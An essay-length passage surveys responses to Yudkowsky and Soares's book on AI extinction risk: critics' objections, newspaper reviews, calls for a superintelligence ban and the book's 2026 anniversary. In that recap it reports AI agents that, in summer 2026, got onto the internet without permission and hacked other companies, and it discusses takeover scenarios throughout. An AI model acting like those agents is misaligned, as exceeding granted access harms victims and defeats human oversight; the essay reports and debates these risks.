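Barnett and colleagues' main objection is to the case as a whole. They ask for a theory of training that makes testable predictions about today's systems, not for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's friendliness weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies could be dismissed as weak evidence of friendliness too, since they might be part of a plot to poison the office.

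The three have an interest in the matter because they founded Mechanize, an AI company. Their essay begins by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. But Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, makes much the same criticism of the book as they do when she calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". This is a fair criticism of how the book uses its examples, because it treats a chatbot's bad behaviour as support for its thesis but gives little weight to good behaviour.

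Calling the theory "unfalsifiable" still goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble to grow as AI systems become more capable and get real chances to act against their makers. If AI agents had such chances for years and never took them, that would count against the theory. Nobody could safely test the final claim, about a system that can defeat all of humanity. Every warning about an unprecedented catastrophe has this problem, and it is a reason to demand more support for the earlier steps.

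### A year later

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They recalled that the book had been an instant bestseller, praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and that a congressman had held it up in the House of Representatives. Most of their recap is about AI agents that did longer and longer tasks and then, in the summer of 2026, got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies. They gave away 1,000 e-books because, they wrote, "we need all hands on deck".

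Both sides can cite these incidents. The agents sought resources and internet access for their own tasks, as Yudkowsky and Soares say goal-directed systems will, and the remark that people rarely catch AI plotting now looks dated. The public also learned of the worst case late, and then found out that it was more serious than the first account had implied. But people noticed, survived and investigated, and engineers can learn from a failure of that kind, as Collier and Barnett expected.

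Neither author has become less worried. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), published on the eve of the anniversary, urged readers to act on the warning signs at once. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. That is lower than MIRI's 90%, but MIRI's figure is conditional on governments failing to act aggressively, while his covers only the next ten years.

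The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) came out of a quarrel with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. His essay separates AI safety from "AI doom" and opens with AI 2027, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely, was about six weeks away, but adds that their median dates were somewhat later.

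A missed date would count against AI 2027 more than against the book, which gives no dates. The two also describe different dangers. In AI 2027, as Collier explains, several competing systems grow more powerful over several years, and humans get plenty of chances to catch them. Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its main premise.

### Wider calls for a ban

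In October 2025, a month after the book came out, more than 800 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and widespread public consent. This was a large step towards Yudkowsky's position, since the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 had not asked for any policy. But a person can support the ban without agreeing to the harder parts of his proposal, such as limits on chips or a ceiling below GPT-4.

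Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the statement and explained why in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that the risk was extremely small. Today's AI scientists, he says, are telling governments that the risk is not small. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states for a worldwide ban. He also notes that Britain's AI Security Institute can test companies' models only if the companies volunteer.

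Browne relies on statements by leading scientists and company heads rather than working through the book's argument. This makes his case easier for a minister to follow, but it depends on a consensus that the experts don't have. His nuclear comparison is most convincing where he says that a bomb cannot copy itself or resist being shut down. Kraus and Collier both take the danger seriously and think that work on existing systems may reduce it.

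Christiano had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much engineers can learn from weaker systems, but by November 2026 he too was asking for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better.

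## How the Guardian received the book, compared with other publications

The Guardian's book critics were kinder to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than Kraus or Collier were. The paper featured it in an autumn preview, reviewed it and then put it on a list of the year's best books. Most of the lines from these notices reproduced elsewhere come from Penguin, whose Bodley Head imprint published the British edition. Publishers choose quotations to sell copies, so these lines reliably show what the critics praised but are poor evidence of any doubts they had.

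### The Guardian's notices

On 6 September 2025, ten days before the American publication date, the Guardian included the book among the biggest of the autumn, in an article whose headline mentioned a new Thomas Pynchon novel and a Margaret Atwood memoir. The preview described Yudkowsky as "one of the tech world's most influential doomsayers" and added that "there are still steps we can take to avert disaster". The quoted lines don't mention the step Yudkowsky and Soares want, which is a worldwide halt to AI development. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) includes the Guardian's article among several "must read" lists, which is generous, since "biggest" refers to how much attention a book will get.

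Readers could easily take the reassuring line for the Guardian's considered verdict, because Penguin's British audiobook page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book credits it only to the Guardian. Penguin's Australian page credits the same words to the autumn preview and quotes the review separately.

David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, wrote that review, which appeared on 22 September as the paper's Book of the Day under a headline about "how AI could kill us all". He found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future "has a duty to read" it. Penguin joins these two remarks with an ellipsis, leaving out what he wrote between them.

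Shariatmadari praises the writing in his first remark and says the subject matters in his second, but he doesn't say in either that the argument succeeds. "Hard to swallow" could mean that the conclusions are unwelcome or difficult to believe, and a critic can recommend a book without agreeing with it.

Anjana Ahuja went further on 3 December, when she chose the book for the Guardian's list of the best science and nature books of 2025. She called it "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible", and promised that readers would finally understand the industry's jargon about tokens and weights. "Plausible" is the clearest judgement of the argument in the quoted Guardian lines, but it is much weaker than the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. In those lines, no Guardian writer says whether governments should adopt the halt.

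### Verdicts elsewhere

Reviewers elsewhere were sharply divided. In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described journalists' reactions as "often polarized", with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Tom Whipple reviewed it for the Times, Adam Becker for the Atlantic, Steven Levy for Wired, Jacob Aron for New Scientist and Grace Byron for the Washington Post. They often judged the writing differently from the argument.

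| Reviewer | On the writing | On the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whipple, Times | Readable, and in places like a thriller | "a credible case for not being mad"; he hopes they are mad anyway, because he sees no way out |
| Becker, Atlantic | "tendentious and rambling", condescending and shallow | Sincere but "just wrong", with no scientific case |
| Levy, Wired | No clear verdict | Probably "too bizarre to be true", though he can't be sure; the remedies are even less likely than extinction |
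| Aron, New Scientist | "extremely readable" | "fatally flawed"; the effort would be better spent on problems such as climate change |
| Byron, Washington Post | A polemic that reads like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs" | The authors know their subject, but their instructions are vague |

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, apparently a reprint of Byron's review, adds that the book's projected consequences are terrifying but not all equally convincing.

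Stephen Marche's review in the New York Times was among the most hostile. He compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. In May 2023 he had told Guardian readers that the apocalypse wasn't coming. If the Guardian had sent him the book, its review would presumably have been similar. A single review depends heavily on whom an editor asks to write it, so Shariatmadari's praise is weak evidence of a settled view at the paper. Ahuja's later choice strengthens that evidence a little, because a second critic had reached a favourable view.

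Much of the disagreement about the writing is a matter of taste. In *Book Review*, published by the AI news site Transformer, the critic agreed that companies must at some point stop building more powerful systems until somebody knows how to make them safe, but found the book smug and a chore to read. Aron found it very readable but thought it was wrong. Shariatmadari's description of the book as "clear" is therefore some evidence about the writing but very little about the danger.

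Transformer's critic also thought Yudkowsky and Soares never properly explain why an AI with different goals would wipe people out, when humans have not wiped out monkeys. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, because people have wanted timber and farmland more than the monkeys. The reply is good, but it supports a fear of severe harm better than a prediction that nobody survives.

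The same critic thought the book described its policy "in the most shocking way possible", and argued that it had no need to mention bombing datacenters because all treaties ultimately rest on the threat of force. Yudkowsky had already answered this in March 2023, when he said he had spelled out the consequences so that honest opponents could object to them. Leaving out the bombing would probably have won the book kinder reviews, but it would also have hidden the part of the plan that readers had most reason to question.

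Whipple came closest to the Guardian's reviewers and arguably went further, since he could not see how humanity would avoid the outcome. On release day, MIRI named his review one of its two favourites. The Guardian was therefore not the only British daily to take the book seriously, and Whipple's paper is usually placed to its right. These verdicts do not suggest a simple division between left and right.

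### Two magazines on both sides

Penguin's audiobook page advertises "a Guardian and New Statesman book of the year". Ahuja's list supports the Guardian part. The New Statesman part is the publisher's claim, and that magazine had published one of the book's most scornful reviews. The magazine could still have named it a book of the year, because individual contributors often make those choices, but the label leaves out the disagreement.

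In *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (New Statesman, 28 October 2025), Gareth Watkins wrote that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everyone. Watkins was more interested in the man than in the case for a halt. He read the book as a response to mortality, drawing on the critic Frank Kermode's argument that stories about the end of the world give shape to lives lived in the middle of history. He quoted what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19, and concluded that Yudkowsky had been writing "about and against death" all along.

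This is an interesting reading of Yudkowsky's motives, but it has no bearing on whether his argument is correct. He may fear death more than most people do and still be right about the danger of AI. Watkins himself said he could not tell readers whether AI would one day kill everyone.

Watkins also made mistakes about Yudkowsky's position. He wrote that Yudkowsky now thinks AI can never be aligned, but Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed called alignment possible in principle. He also thought the book had made Yudkowsky respectable by dropping his opinions, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes, and Vice had made a similar mistake about the op-ed more than two years earlier. The book still includes the threat to bomb datacenters.

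The Spectator published one article on each side. In *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, which ran in the magazine's World edition in September, Paul Wood called the book important and urged readers to consider its arguments. Soares told him that a person born today was more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school, and that states should be ready, as a last resort, to bomb a datacenter even if it belonged to a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

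Wood quoted two people who disagreed with the book. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called its extinction story "crap", said nobody knows how to build such a machine, and compared Yudkowsky and Sam Altman to charlatans who once went from town to town announcing the end of the world and "pocketing money". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance that AI would kill everyone at "2 percent or higher". He wanted regulation and international bodies able to pause AI work, but thought stopping it now was politically impossible. He also said people must weigh the risk against the diseases and other dangers that AI might help them overcome.

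Aaronson also endorses the book on Penguin's Australian page, where he says that readers will probably finish it convinced that governments should be more cautious. His endorsement gives little sign of how far his 2% is from the authors' confidence. There may be a similar gap behind Shariatmadari's "duty to read".

Wood settled on caution if there was even the slimmest chance of losing all life on Earth. A reader can accept that principle without believing the book's prediction. But the principle needs some limit, since almost any large undertaking carries a conceivable chance of disaster. Aaronson's point about the benefits of AI is one reason to set a limit.

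In *The end is nigh*, published in the magazine's British edition on 18 October, James Ball (2025) disliked nearly everything about the book. He thought its parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety", and noticed that in most of them the sceptics mock a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. He did credit the book with a deft explanation of how current models work, but thought it failed to explain how they would lead to one that kills everyone, or why safeguards would inevitably fail.

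He criticized the halt most harshly. By his account, nuclear powers would monitor AI research everywhere and attack any country that pursued it, which might start a nuclear war that destroyed humanity before AI could. He doubted that China would stand by while the United States struck North Korea. This is a serious objection to the enforcement plan, and the quoted Guardian lines contain nothing like it. But he left out the diplomacy that Soares wants governments to try first, so his summary makes the plan sound quicker to use force than it is.

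### Whether the Observer's review counts

On 28 September 2025, six days after Shariatmadari's review, Ian Leslie reviewed the book for the Observer. He praised its "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee" and found it great fun, considering its subject. But he doubted that superintelligence was close, or that it was likely to destroy humanity if it came.

This dissenting review was not a Guardian review, because the Observer, formerly the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, had changed owners by then. Guardian Media Group had owned the Observer since 1993, but legal ownership passed to Tortoise Media on 22 April 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Tortoise plans for The Observer*, describes a paper with its own website, a new editor-in-chief, James Harding, and a new literary editor, Tom Gatti, who had recently been acting editor of the New Statesman. About half of the Observer's staff chose to move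 to the new owner.

The Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, took a 9% stake in Tortoise as part of the sale. ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* covered the sale and the journalists' strike against it. This small stake gives the Guardian's editors no say over who reviews a book, so Leslie's doubts are part of the Observer's coverage, not the Guardian's. However, the Observer articles in Horváthová's sample are from 2022 and 2023, when the two papers had the same owner.

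### 2026, and the charge that the industry wrote the story

Three non-exhaustive searches found no independent account of Guardian reporting in 2026 on Yudkowsky, Soares or a halt. Other outlets seldom write about a newspaper's ordinary coverage, so this is little reason to think the paper lost interest. The British press also had plenty to report that year. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

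In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay that Prospect published on 7 October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball asked why journalists had given these two claims so much attention when neither was new. He named Yudkowsky and Soares's book among the earlier warnings. In his view, reporters assume that the people who make a technology understand it best, and AI companies have exploited this assumption, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks talk of danger even flatters the companies, because it implies that only a genius could have made something so powerful. Ball wants critics to challenge that framing instead of arguing about probabilities. Three weeks earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) had argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators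 on AI.

The philosopher Huw Price had already partly answered this in his endorsement of the book, where he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares do not come from the AI industry and were writing about the risks before it existed in its present form. He is right about the dates, and Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who did not work for AI companies either. But Price makes Yudkowsky and Soares sound more detached from the industry than they are. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google. Yudkowsky helped the founders of DeepMind meet their first major backer, and Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. If anything, these connections suggest that the industry got some of the extinction story from Yudkowsky, rather than the reverse, as Ball claims.

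The accusation about money also doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares well. MIRI reports that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in. But MIRI was asking donors for $6 million at the time, so its staff do depend on people taking the alarm seriously.

Samrat X and Sharma (2026) gave a more general reply in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, written for the Indian site Newslaundry. They allowed that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but warned that dismissing the danger can be catastrophic.

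Ball is more persuasive about journalists than about the danger. He describes the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire hearing Geoffrey Hinton call Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" and replying only with a stunned "Wow. Oh my god." She would have done better to ask how anyone arrives at 10%. Reviewers of the book had more to assess because Yudkowsky and Soares set out their reasons at length, and James Ball and Transformer's critic both named steps they thought were missing.
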